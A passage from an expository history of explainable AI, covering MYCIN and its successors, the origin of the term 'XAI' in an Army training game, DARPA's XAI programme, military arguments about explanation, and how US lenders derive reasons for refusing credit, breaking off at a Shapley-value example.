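Only the fifth condition is evidence. The fourth keeps MYCIN from asking whether a small child drinks alcohol. The first three state when the rule applies, and because the program checks the conditions in order, they also move it from the general question of whether this is meningitis to the narrower one of whether it is bacterial. Physicians narrow down a diagnosis similarly, so a teacher would want to point this out. But the program stores all five as conditions joined by "and", and doesn't record which are medical and which are there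 to manage the conversation.

Woods had complained that one kind of link in a network could stand for several different things. Clancey made the same complaint about rules and asked, "What's in a Rule?"

### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey divided the knowledge that the rules left out into three kinds, and illustrated them with MYCIN's rule about steroids. Rule 543 applies when a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence of the organism is only circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. It suggests *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (.1).

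A strategy is a plan for what to consider and when. For example, a physician who has concluded that a patient has bacterial meningitis next looks for anything that would widen the list of possible causes, such as steroid use. This plan is not specific to meningitis, and Clancey wanted to write strategies in terms that would suit any disease.

Structure is the set of classifications that connects the plan to particular medical facts. A patient on steroids is one kind of "compromised host", a patient with weakened defences. The three organisms are all gram-negative rods, which are among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. MYCIN had almost none of these classifications, and its rules did not include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

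Support is the reason the rule is correct. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.

Clancey tested his ideas about support with a small program that covered MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. He noticed that bacterial infections tend to follow a script in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and produces symptoms. The program related the evidence in each rule to a step in the script. For the rule about alcoholics, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat get into the lungs, and that an alcoholic is a compromised host and therefore susceptible to infection. The reader still has to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that the blood can carry it from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

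Clancey argues that rules written in terms of this causal knowledge would be hard to use, because nobody can observe most of the causal steps. A physician usually works out how the bacteria got in after she has decided which bacteria they are, and she uses that story to check that everything fits. A program that worked backward through the story, trying to confirm each step, would be inefficient and would often find no evidence either way. So the argument that justifies a diagnosis may be quite different from the reasoning that a good diagnostician, or a good program, uses to reach it. Anyone who wants a program to justify its advice must then decide how closely to link the two.

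To capture strategy and structure, Clancey rebuilt MYCIN's rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which keeps its plans separate from its medical facts. One plan is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." When bacterial meningitis is a possible diagnosis, the program looks up the organisms filed under "unusual causes" and adds them to its list. It also asks whether the patient is a compromised host before it asks about white blood cells, because physicians ask the broader question first. NEOMYCIN could therefore give a medical reason for the order of many of its questions.

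The work took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the rules, because only they could tell what each condition was for. The gap also reappeared in NEOMYCIN's plans, where Clancey admits that some of the ordering was as implicit as anything in MYCIN. He examined a number of other expert systems and found none that represented support.

### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a dose

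The easiest way to justify a program's rules is to have someone write a supporting sentence next to each one. Wallis and Shortliffe did this in an experimental program that also rated concepts by complexity, so that it could leave out steps that were too simple or too advanced for a particular user. But a programmer can change a rule and forget to update the sentence. The computer stores the sentence as a string of characters, so it can't detect that the two no longer agree.

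Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes a more ambitious approach, which he developed at MIT. He compares an expert system to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder, though whoever wrote the recipe presumably knew. His idea was to have a computer write the expert system from general principles and record how it did so.

Swartout worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that Gorry and others at MIT had built to help physicians prescribe digitalis. The drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the right dose is not far below a poisonous one. In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows use the program and say their questions aloud, and he answered them himself. One asked why the program would temporarily reduce the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was going to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.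 The program could not have given that answer because it could only translate its own code. It reported setting "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75, then added a line about where it had stored that fact.

XPLAIN starts with two bodies of knowledge. The domain model holds facts about causes. Low potassium and high calcium in the blood each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and so does too much digitalis. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The domain principles are general instructions, such as this one for anticipating a drug's poisonous effects:

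1. Look for any finding that can cause a dangerous change which too much of the drug can also cause.
2. If the patient has that finding, reduce the dose.

The part of XPLAIN that writes the program searches the domain model for findings that fit step 1. It finds low potassium and high calcium, and writes an instruction to reduce the dose for each. Before combining the instructions, it checks that neither finding causes the other, because reducing the dose twice for one underlying problem would be too much. It also checks that having both is worse than having one. Then it saves the whole derivation.

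When the finished program asks for a patient's potassium level and the physician types "why?", it can go back through this derivation. It answers that it is checking for digitalis toxicity, that low potassium and excess digitalis have the same effect on the heart, and that it will therefore reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the physician then asks why it needs the calcium level, the answer is shorter and refers back to potassium. Swartout also marked some steps as being of interest only to programmers, and the program leaves these out of its answers to physicians.

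Writing the principles down exposed a medical error. The old program had treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as a condition that makes the heart sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema failed XPLAIN's test for combining dose reductions, so Swartout and his colleagues went back to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis by the kidneys, which makes the drug accumulate. Printing the old program's rule might never have revealed the error. The discovery is probably the paper's best evidence that justifications are worth the trouble, though it concerns building a program rather than using one. To show the quality of the answers, Swartout relies on printing the old and new ones for readers to compare.

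XPLAIN's justifications also stop sooner than they appear to. In one example, a patient has a calcium level of 13, above the threshold of 11, and the program reduces the dose:

0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20

XPLAIN can explain why it made a reduction. But it prompted the developer for numbers such as 0.8, so it has no medical reason for choosing 0.8 over 0.7. Similarly, its domain model records that low potassium affects the heart's rhythm, but not how. XPLAIN gives the physician one more level of explanation than MYCIN did, but the facts at that level are as unexplained as MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

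The main drawback is that someone must build the program this way from the beginning. Swartout considered recovering the principles from a finished program instead, but concluded that this would take just as much medical knowledge and that the same code might fit several different reasons. His own reconstruction covered major portions of the Digitalis Advisor but not all of it.

A later project at the University of Southern California, Explainable Expert Systems, extended the approach. Paris's final report on the project, *Explainable Expert Systems*, illustrates this with a program that advises people on how to improve their Lisp code. One piece of advice is to replace the command `setq` with `setf`. An ordinary expert system would contain that advice as a rule. In the new system, someone had recorded that `setq` assigns a value to a simple variable, that `setf` can also assign values to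 other kinds of storage, and that replacing a command with a more general one makes a program easier to maintain. The system derived its advice from these facts and kept the derivation, so it could give the user the reason.

Paris remarks in a footnote that some readers will think the advice is wrong, and that this makes the reason even more important. A programmer who sees only "replace `setq` with `setf`" can accept or ignore the advice, but if she knows that it depends on a claim about maintenance, she can reject that claim. Vredenburgh's job applicants also needed a reason so that they had something specific to dispute.

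The project also tried to let users ask again when they did not understand. MYCIN and its successors gave each explanation in one fixed form. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, had their system record the goal of each explanation and its assumptions about the user, so that it could interpret a follow-up question or explain a misunderstood point another way. All this required even more writing by hand. For example, the Lisp adviser's facts included that a program is an object with parts and that a user owns it.

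### Explanations built separately

Swartout had kept the justification tied to the program, but Michael Wick and William Thompson separated the two. They thought existing explanations were little more than a trace of a system's steps, and so suited the engineers who maintained the system much better than the people who used it. *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1992) sets out this view at length. *Reconstructive Explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1989) had already proposed treating explanation as a problem in its own right. A second program, with its own knowledge of the subject and able to solve the original problem itself, would construct an argument for the first program's conclusion.

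For a patient on steroids for whom MYCIN suggests *E. coli*, the trace would list the rules in the order MYCIN happened to try them, including those that failed. The separate explainer could start with the steroids, go on to the weakened defences and the bacteria already in the body, and end with the infection, leaving out everything else. A specialist would present the case to a colleague in roughly the same way, even if she had first thought of the diagnosis quite differently.

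Such an explainer can tailor the content and order of its explanations to the listener, and in principle nobody has to rebuild the original system to use it. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) applied the idea outside medicine, to manufacturing.

But the user can no longer be sure that the argument she reads led to the advice. Suppose MYCIN had arrived at *E. coli* through a faulty rule. An explainer with enough medical knowledge to solve the case itself might still produce an excellent argument for *E. coli*, and the fault would remain until it harmed a later patient. If the explainer could not find any argument, that would be a useful warning. Post-hoc explanations of learned models raise the same worry.

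Whether the loss matters depends on who is asking. A physician treating this patient wants to know whether *E. coli* is likely, and a sound independent argument may help her more than a faithful trace of a muddled search. She could give that argument to the patient or a colleague as her own reason. The same argument would not help an engineer find the faulty rule, and it could mislead a hospital trying to find out why the program went wrong. XPLAIN's record could help all of them, but only with programs that XPLAIN had written.

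Swartout also saw some use for inaccurate explanations. He observed that good teachers tell "white lies" when they give a beginner a simple account and correct it later. An older version of the Digitalis Advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, and a newer version adjusted the cut to the potassium level. He suggested that a program might explain the old method first and then describe the difference. Such a program would have information about how its first account was wrong, which a separate explainer normally lacks.

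### What MYCIN knew

In the 1970s Clancey labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". In 1993 he called this label fatuous and wrote that a better title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." The rules were one group's written descriptions of what a few doctors could do, and carrying the printout in his pocket had not given Clancey the doctors' abilities. He had the full text of the tetracycline rule but did not understand it or much of the medicine behind it.

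He kept the division into strategy, structure and support. He still thought it important to separate a program's procedure from its facts about the subject, and to make explicit the classifications that connect them. He regretted calling the strategies "domain-independent", which had led some people to dismiss the idea. He now said the strategies were general because they used variables in place of particular diseases.

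In 1983 he had treated the support for a rule, its justification, as objective documentation of why the rule is correct. By 1993 he preferred to call it a design rationale, which records what was wrong with the previous version of the rule and for what use. Circumstances change, and people can find any number of arguments for or against the same rule. He had also blamed careless design when the meanings of terms drifted. In MYCIN, for instance, "significant" had come to mean both that a patient showed signs of infection and that a culture was free of contamination. He now thought that such drift happens whenever people keep using and extending a set of rules, and that no notation could prevent it.

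The tetracycline rule suggests that he was right about only part of a justification. Whether the drug settles in growing bones does not depend on who is asking, so a rationale that got this wrong would be wrong in every hospital. But how much blackened teeth should count depends on what other drugs are available and how sick the child is, so a rule that is sensible in one clinic may need a different defence in another.

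The larger change concerned the people who receive an explanation. The MYCIN team had imagined that knowledge passed only from experts to engineers to users. Clancey compared the engineers to priests who receive the word from above and pass it on as commandments. This view left no room for a physician who already had her own ways of describing her patients, or who might know that a rule did not suit them. Drawing on work by Etienne Wenger, he argued that a program is transparent only to a community whose practices let its members make sense of it.

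For example, NEOMYCIN contained a classification of diseases, and the old plan would have been to teach it to students. Clancey now wanted students to ask who had drawn it up, what it glossed over, where specialists disagreed about it and how they settled their disagreements. The program doesn't contain the answers, and a better record of its reasoning wouldn't add them, so they have to come from physicians. This fits the view that a person in a role owes the reasons for advice even when a machine gives it, although Clancey was writing about learning and design, not duties. He also offered no experiment to show that students taught this way would become better doctors.

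He said that if he had held these views in 1975, he would have given medical students the original MYCIN before building GUIDON, and shown them cases that it handled well. Then he would have challenged them to find patients in the clinic on whom it failed, and to explain why.

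## Where the term "explainable AI" came from

At the time of MYCIN and XPLAIN, researchers usually wrote about a program's "explanation capability", treating explanation as one of several things the program could do. Swartout, Paris and Moore called their project Explainable Expert Systems, which applied the adjective to the whole program. The name suited their method, since they had to build a program from its principles up before it could justify its advice.

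The abstract of *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) mentions an "explanation capability", and the introduction an "Explainable AI (XAI)" feature. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) repeats an earlier survey's claim that this paper was the first to use the abbreviation. Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, also dates its earliest quotation to 2004, but that quotation comes from the same paper. Neither source describes a search for older uses, so there may be earlier ones. Van Lent and colleagues don't claim to have invented the phrase. They had test versions of their software in classrooms from the summer of 2002 and may well have used the name then.

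The idea of explainable AI is older than the term. Schwalbe and Finzel trace it to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed programs that would store their knowledge in a formal language that people could understand and correct. Van Lent and colleagues themselves list MYCIN, Explainable Expert Systems and a program called Debrief as predecessors. Debrief, which Johnson described in 1994, let the simulated pilots in an air combat program justify their decisions after a mission. It stored each pilot's state during the mission, recalled the state at a chosen moment, altered parts of it and checked whether the pilot would still have made the same decision. If changing one fact changed the decision, Debrief reported that fact as critical.

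### A training game for infantry captains

Van Lent worked at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, and Fisher and Mancuso worked at Quicksilver Software, a game company. The two organisations built Full Spectrum Command, a computer game for the US Army that trains captains to command a company of light infantry. The trainee leads about 120 simulated soldiers, in three to five platoons, through a copy of the Army's urban training site at Fort Benning, Georgia.

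She first plans the mission by giving each platoon a task for each phase. During the mission she sees only what an officer on the ground would see, and she can change her orders as the fight develops. Afterward there is an after-action review, like those the Army holds after live exercises, to work out what happened, why, and what the commander could have done better.

An order passes through several layers before any soldier moves. If the trainee tells a platoon to clear a building, the program divides both the task and the platoon:

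```
clear building                      platoon
    secure the perimeter            one squad
    assault the building            the other squads
        clear each floor            a squad
            clear each room         a fire team of four
```

Another part of the software handles immediate reactions, such as taking cover or returning fire. Van Lent and colleagues worried that trainees would feel their orders made no difference, or would blame the AI for failures caused by their own plans. Explaining how an order led to a squad's movements makes it harder for trainees to blame the AI for their own mistakes.

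During the mission, the program logs every shot, every new unit or task, and every change to either. A mission lasts between 30 minutes and two hours and produces thousands or tens of thousands of records. In the review, the trainee and her instructor replay the mission along a timeline that marks important events, such as a death or a unit's first contact with the enemy. They can stop at any point, click on a friendly soldier and pick one of five questions about his platoon:

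| Question on the menu | Sample answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| What is the platoon's mission? | To clear a building, first securing the perimeter and then assaulting the building |
| What is the platoon's mission status? | One squad is securing the perimeter, and another is waiting to assault |
| How is the platoon task organized? | Into three squads, of 9, 9 and 7 soldiers |
| How many soldiers are in the platoon? | 25, of whom 2 are dead and 1 is wounded |
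| What is the platoon's ammo status? | No heavy ammunition left, and more than 75% of the light ammunition gone |

The program inserts details from the log into prewritten English sentences, such as "2nd platoon's mission is clear building." The menu is fixed so that the trainee can ask only questions the program can answer.

None of the five questions is a "why" question. Van Lent and colleagues write that explainable AI should ideally show the user a chain of reasoning from her order to the resulting behaviour. The answer about the platoon's mission shows one link of that chain, and most of the other answers are status reports. Unlike Debrief, the program could not test what would have happened if the facts had been different.

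The paper also uses the name differently from most later writers. In it, "the Explainable AI (XAI)" means the part of the software that answers the questions. The AI that controls the soldiers is a separate system with its own name.

### The missing answers

Early versions of the game also answered questions about squads and fire teams. The developers removed these answers, partly to keep captains' attention on the platoons, which they command directly, and partly because the answers exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. The mismatches arose because the Army's experts could not agree on how to interpret the doctrine and the developers were short of time. According to van Lent and colleagues, nobody would notice the mismatches by watching the soldiers move.

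Concentrating on platoons makes sense for a captain, who leaves the squads to her lieutenants. Hiding the departures from doctrine is harder to defend. The team withdrew explanations that had revealed a fault in the software. This has some justification in a training game, since a student might otherwise learn the wrong drill. But a lender that dropped a reason from its refusal letters because the reason was improper would be hiding the fault from the person most likely to complain about it.

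The program also couldn't answer if a trainee asked, "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?" Its task knowledge put the perimeter first but did not include the reason. Clancey had found the same gap in MYCIN's tetracycline rule. Van Lent and colleagues knew the research and considered two familiar remedies. They could write a reason next to every task, or have the program work out its tasks from first principles, as XPLAIN had done with doses of digitalis. They preferred the second, partly because it would ensure that the explanation matched the behaviour, but they had not built it.

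In 2003 the Army Research Institute evaluated the game as a teaching tool. Of the soldiers who used it in their captains' course, 60% thought it had high training value and 18% thought it had little or none. The results did not cover the explanations. Van Lent and colleagues planned a separate evaluation of whether the answers met trainees' needs, so the first program known to be called "XAI" went into use before anyone had measured whether its explanations helped.

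### DARPA's programme

Word Spy's next quotation after 2004 dates from 2016 and matches DARPA's description of its new programme, Explainable Artificial Intelligence. The agency planned the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Gunning (2016) presented the reason for it to a meeting of prospective bidders in his slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, writing that machine learning had become the core technology of AI and that its models were "opaque, non-intuitive, and difficult for people to understand."

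Gunning listed six questions that users could not get answered. Two are about why the system made a particular decision and why it did not choose something different. Three are about the system's general reliability, including where it does well, where it goes wrong and when to rely on it. The sixth is how a user can correct a mistake. The menu in Full Spectrum Command includes none of these questions, and a record of one mission could not show how reliable a system is in general.

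In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The term therefore applied to the whole system and no longer to a component that reported on it. They say DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" because it wanted to make systems understandable through effective explanations. The choice also reflected an interest in the psychology of explanation.

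It is unclear whether DARPA took the name from the training game. Gunning and Aha do not cite van Lent and colleagues, and in their one paragraph on the older work they say that a summary of a program's inner workings had not been a sufficient explanation. But there was some continuity, since one of the programme's test problems had a drone explain its behaviour in an after-action review. Clancey also joined the group that advised on the psychology of explanation, as he records in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

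DARPA's intended user was someone who depends on a system's decisions and has to manage it. In one of Gunning and Aha's two examples, an intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that searches large collections of video and other data, and must decide which to report and which are false alarms. In the other, an operator sends an autonomous vehicle on missions and must decide what to entrust to it next time. Both may have to answer for what they do with the machine's output as part of their jobs. The intended users did not include the people in the analyst's videos or in the path of the operator's vehicle. DARPA's programme was therefore about explanations for role holders and had little to do with what a decision subject, such as a refused applicant, could demand.

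Gunning had told bidders to expect 8 to 12 developer teams, each costing about $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA chose 11, along with one team of psychologists. The developers followed three broad strategies:

- Deep explanation changes a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or adds a part that generates explanations. A team at Raytheon BBN matched individual units in a network to concepts, so that the system could say that it had identified a bicycle by its two wheels and handlebars.
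- Interpretable models included lists of rules and diagrams of causes.
- Model induction infers a simpler, approximate model from the behaviour of a black box, as many post-hoc methods do.

Gunning and Aha illustrate the need for these strategies with a graph that ranks neural networks as the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees as the reverse. They call the graph "notional", meaning that it illustrates a tendency and does not plot measurements. Many people have since repeated the trade-off as if it were a finding. Schwalbe and Finzel note that Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for using interpretable models instead of opaque ones.

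The Naval Research Laboratory supervised the evaluations, which compared how people did on a task under four conditions. In three of them, people used the same explainable system with full explanations, partial explanations or none. In the fourth, they used the best ordinary system, which could not explain itself. The comparison with the ordinary system matters because a team might have made its model less accurate in order to explain it. If people did better with explanations than without them, but no better than with the ordinary system, the explanations would only have made up for a weaker model.

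The evaluators could ask users whether they were satisfied with an explanation, test whether users could predict what the system would do, record how well users did the task, and check whether users trusted the system when they should. The reasoning behind this framework, as Mueller and colleagues describe it, is that explanations should give users a better mental model of the system and improve their performance, and that appropriate trust should follow.

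### What the experiments found

By the end of the programme, about 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies, according to Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by the DARPA manager who led the programme in its later years. Turek's conclusions are cautious:

- Users prefer a system that explains its decisions to one that only gives them.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need the help.
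- They help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse.
- Being able to give the system advice increases users' trust well beyond what explanations achieve alone.

Turek gives no effect sizes for these conclusions, and the only source on that slide is a May 2019 report on the first round of evaluations. About 10,800 of the participants, or 85%, worked through the experiments unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Presumably few were intelligence analysts or drone operators. Someone paid a small sum to sort pictures also doesn't have to justify the result to a commander, so we can learn little from the studies about whether people want more reasons when they have to answer for a decision.

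The least informative finding is that users prefer explanations. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), which uses a program that teaches chess concepts, argues that most explanations, correct or not, make users more satisfied. DARPA had asked for better measures than satisfaction, but a review cited in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that much of the literature still relied on questionnaires and interviews about satisfaction.

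Some of the programme's techniques improved the models themselves. Researchers at Berkeley used an explanation method to check whether an image classifier was using the right part of a picture before it gave its final answer. The classifier's accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Nobody had to read an explanation for this to work, so the result supports using explanation methods as engineering tools more than it supports explaining things to users.

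Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tested software that checks medical images for collapsed lungs and explains its answer by showing similar examples from its training. Radiologists could predict the software's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. This is a success by the standard of DARPA's framework, because the radiologists understood how the software would behave. But a radiologist is responsible for the diagnosis, and being able to predict the software's answer does not establish whether that answer is right.

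Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on one of the developer teams, concluded that developers must tailor explanations closely to the situation. Their conclusion is a reason to doubt that a general-purpose explanation tool would work, and it fits the view that what people need to know depends on the job they are doing.

Schwalbe and Finzel report that the term "XAI" became popular among researchers after DARPA published its paper. They cite a 2018 survey for this but identify the paper as Gunning and Aha's 2019 article, so the survey must have meant an earlier announcement. They also give some credit to the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018 and gave companies a legal reason to take an interest. They don't count publications, but they reviewed more than 50 surveys of XAI by 2021, a large number for a field that had only had its popular name for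 a few years. The intended uses had also widened by November 2017, when *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) listed medicine, finance, law and transport alongside military and security uses.

Word Spy's entry for "explainable AI" shows how much the term's meaning had changed. It defines explainable AI as a form of AI based on machine learning, but its earliest quotation describes Full Spectrum Command, in which programmers had written the soldiers' tasks by hand.

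### Soldiers who account for their decisions

The military argument for explanation continued beyond DARPA's programme. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a notice from the US Defense Department's testing office, repeats the claim that autonomous systems will be less effective if they cannot explain themselves to users. C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, reports that Thomas Kenney, the chief data officer of US Special Operations Command, told an industry conference in Florida that an "algorithm needs to tell us why it made the decision it did." In the reporter's paraphrase, he said this was no different from expecting a Navy SEAL team to explain its decisions after a deployment. Kenney said that, at the time, his command asked the engineer why he had coded the algorithm as he did.

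This closely resembles the view that a system should give reasons because it has taken over a human role. A SEAL team must account for its decisions to the people who sent it, whatever equipment it used, so a machine that does the team's work should produce the same account. But the comparison leaves out that a debriefing works partly because commanders can reprimand or retrain a team whose reasons are poor, and the team's members know this when they make their decisions. A program's explanation gives the commander information, but she or another officer still has to answer for the mission.

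Kenney also argued that AI systems would have to explain their decisions to each other, because he expected future wars to move so fast that the systems would make decisions together, perhaps without a human in charge. This is a requirement for coordination between machines and is unrelated to the duties of a SEAL team, since no commander would receive the explanation.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers need to predict what a system will do much more than they need to know why it does it. Many autonomous weapons that have been in service for decades contain no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals, for example, follows a simple rule, and a soldier can use it responsibly if she knows when it will and won't work.

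Wood accepts that some future systems will be opaque, but he doubts that explanations will help the people who use them in combat. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission. If a person can intervene, she may have only moments to do so. A short explanation may omit the detail that matters, and a long one takes too much time. Explanations can also look informative when they aren't. Wood takes an example from Rudin in which two heatmaps mark the parts of a dog photograph that influenced a classifier. The heatmap showing evidence for a Siberian husky looks very similar to the one showing evidence for a transverse flute.

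Wood compares an opaque system to a combat dog. A good handler knows when her dog will behave and when it may not, although she has no access to its reasons. An animal psychologist may know more about what drives dogs in general but predict this one less well. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including a faster, more frantic kind when Buddy knows there is food nearby. Knowing this would not help a stranger much, because they don't know how fast Buddy normally sniffs. Wood therefore wants each system to have a dedicated handler who has trained with it. He fears that commanders will treat explainability as a formality and hand the system to someone who barely knows it.

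Wood and DARPA disagree less about the goal than about how to reach it. DARPA's definition of explainable AI includes conveying how a system will behave in future, and its evaluators tested whether users could predict that. They differ over whether users learn this better from explanations or from long practice. Wood favors practice, but he supports his view with analogies rather than experiments. Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong and in unusual cases is some evidence against him, because a handler's experience is least likely to be enough then. The finding comes mostly from people who were not under fire, so it does not address his point about time.

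Wood's main historical example also supports his argument less clearly than he suggests. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. Wood blames a poor interface, bad communication and overconfidence in the ship's combat system, rather than opacity. But a poor interface is partly a failure to explain, and DARPA's programme required every developer team to design an explanation interface as well as a model.

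Wood agrees that explanations are useful after a mission, when engineers want to know why a system did something unexpected. Kenney's SEAL team also explains its actions afterwards, but to its commanders. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians, an investigator will want to know why, and will not be satisfied to hear that the handler knew the weapon well. So an officer may need predictability to decide whether to use a system, and reasons to account for what it did, but a system may provide only one of these.

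### The term in 2025 and 2026

"XAI" now usually refers to a field of research, which Schwalbe and Finzel defined in 2021 as the area concerned with explaining an AI system's decisions. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* describes the field's aim as making modern AI models transparent by offering explanations to human users. *Beyond Satisfaction* calls DARPA's guidelines an important focal point for the field. The term once referred to a component of a game, then to a kind of system, and now covers work on almost any model whose outputs people find hard to understand.

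The relation between "explainable AI" and "interpretability" remains unsettled. DARPA rejected "interpretable" as the name of its programme but called one of the programme's strategies "interpretable models", which made interpretability a means to explainability. Schwalbe and Finzel use a separate name, interpretable machine learning, for the work of building such models. Researchers who study what the internal parts of a large language model compute usually call their field mechanistic interpretability, and many of them would not describe it as XAI. Most of the practitioners interviewed in 2025 likewise associated interpretability with a model's inner workings.

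*Beyond Explainable AI* (2026) makes the sharpest distinction, reserving "explainable" for black boxes with approximate explanations. By that definition, Full Spectrum Command was not explainable AI, because its answers came directly from a log of what the program had done.

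## How lenders produce reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit has to give the applicant its reasons, usually in a letter called an adverse action notice. Congress imposed this duty in 1976, when a loan officer might decide by judgement or by adding up points on a printed table. The duty now also applies to lenders that use machine learning. Lending is a good test of the idea that the demand for explanations comes with a role, because the lender's role has stayed much the same while the technology has changed.

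### Why Congress required reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 at first prohibited discrimination by sex or marital status. Lenders at the time often refused to give a married woman credit in her own name, or ignored part of her income. In 1976 Congress extended the Act to race, religion, age and several other grounds, and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A Senate committee called this requirement "a strong and necessary adjunct to the antidiscrimination purpose of the legislation."

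The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that now writes the rules under the Act, sets out the purposes of the duty in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). A lender that knows it must explain a refusal has less freedom to discriminate. An applicant who knows the reason can try to improve her credit standing, or correct the record if the lender relied on wrong information. These are close to the interests on which Vredenburgh bases a moral right to explanation. Congress also expected the notices to increase competition between lenders.

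This history only partly supports the view that lenders owe reasons because they are lenders. People had lent money for centuries without a general legal duty to explain a refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 made a lender that relied on a credit report name the company that supplied it, but the lender generally did not have to disclose its own reasons. Congress later required lenders to give reasons because it wanted to stop discrimination. Some lenders already used scorecards, which Fair, Isaac and Company had sold since 1958, but machines were not the main cause of the new duty, which covered a loan officer's hunch as much as a score.

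Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, the lender must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender cannot just tell her that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation sets no number of reasons, though according to its official commentary, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

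As the CFPB explains, a lender must disclose the factors it actually considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. Its commentary gives the example of "age of automobile". But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can comply with the law without justifying the refusal. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

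The FCRA separately requires a lender that used a credit bureau's score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit. Listing these factors does not satisfy the ECOA, because they explain the bureau's score, and the lender may have refused the applicant for some other reason, such as her income.

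### Reasons from a scorecard

Suppose an applicant has been in her job for eight months. She made one late payment, six months ago, uses 60% of the limits on her credit cards, and opened her oldest account four years ago. An imaginary lender approves anyone who scores at least 170 on this scorecard:

| Factor | Fewest points | Middle | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | Under 1 year: 20 | 1 year to under 5: 35 | 5 years or more: 50 |
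| Late payments in past two years | Two or more: 15 | One: 45 | None: 70 |
| Share of card limits in use | Over 70%: 20 | Over 30% to 70%: 40 | 30% or less: 60 |
| Age of oldest account | Under 3 years: 25 | 3 to 10 years: 40 | Over 10 years: 55 |

She gets 20 + 45 + 40 + 40 = 145 points, and the lender refuses her. Because the score is a sum, the lender can find its reasons by subtracting her points for each factor from the maximum for that factor. She lost 30 points for her time in the job, 25 for the late payment, 20 for her card balances and 15 for the age of her oldest account. If the lender gives two reasons, they will be her length of employment and her late payment.

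However, the maximum is only one possible baseline. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two others. A lender may compare her points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. It may also use any method that produces substantially similar results. With some invented averages, her shortfalls look like this:

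| Factor | Below the maximum | Below the average for all applicants | Below the average for those who barely passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 50 − 20 = 30 | 34 − 20 = 14 | 28 − 20 = 8 |
| Late payments | 70 − 45 = 25 | 52 − 45 = 7 | 62 − 45 = 17 |
| Share of card limits in use | 60 − 40 = 20 | 50 − 40 = 10 | 42 − 40 = 2 |
| Age of oldest account | 55 − 40 = 15 | 46 − 40 = 6 | 40 − 40 = 0 |

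The two main reasons for refusing her are her job and her card balances when she is compared with all applicants, but her late payment and then her job when she is compared with those who barely passed. The late payment stands out in the last column because most people who barely pass have clean payment records. Someone with two late payments can reach 170 only with full points for everything else.

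The applicant and the scorecard are the same in every case, and each letter would be accurate, but only one would prompt her to pay down her cards. The comparison with people who barely passed seems closest to what she wants to know, since it shows how she differed from those the lender accepted. The regulation doesn't require the lender to tell her which baseline it used.

### Shapley values when two features interact

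On a scorecard, a late payment costs the same number of points whatever else is in the application. In many machine learning models it might matter much more for someone who has just changed jobs. Here is a smaller model that predicts the chance of default from only two features:

| | No late payment | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| A year or more in the job | 4% | 8% |
| Under a year in the job | 6% | 20% |

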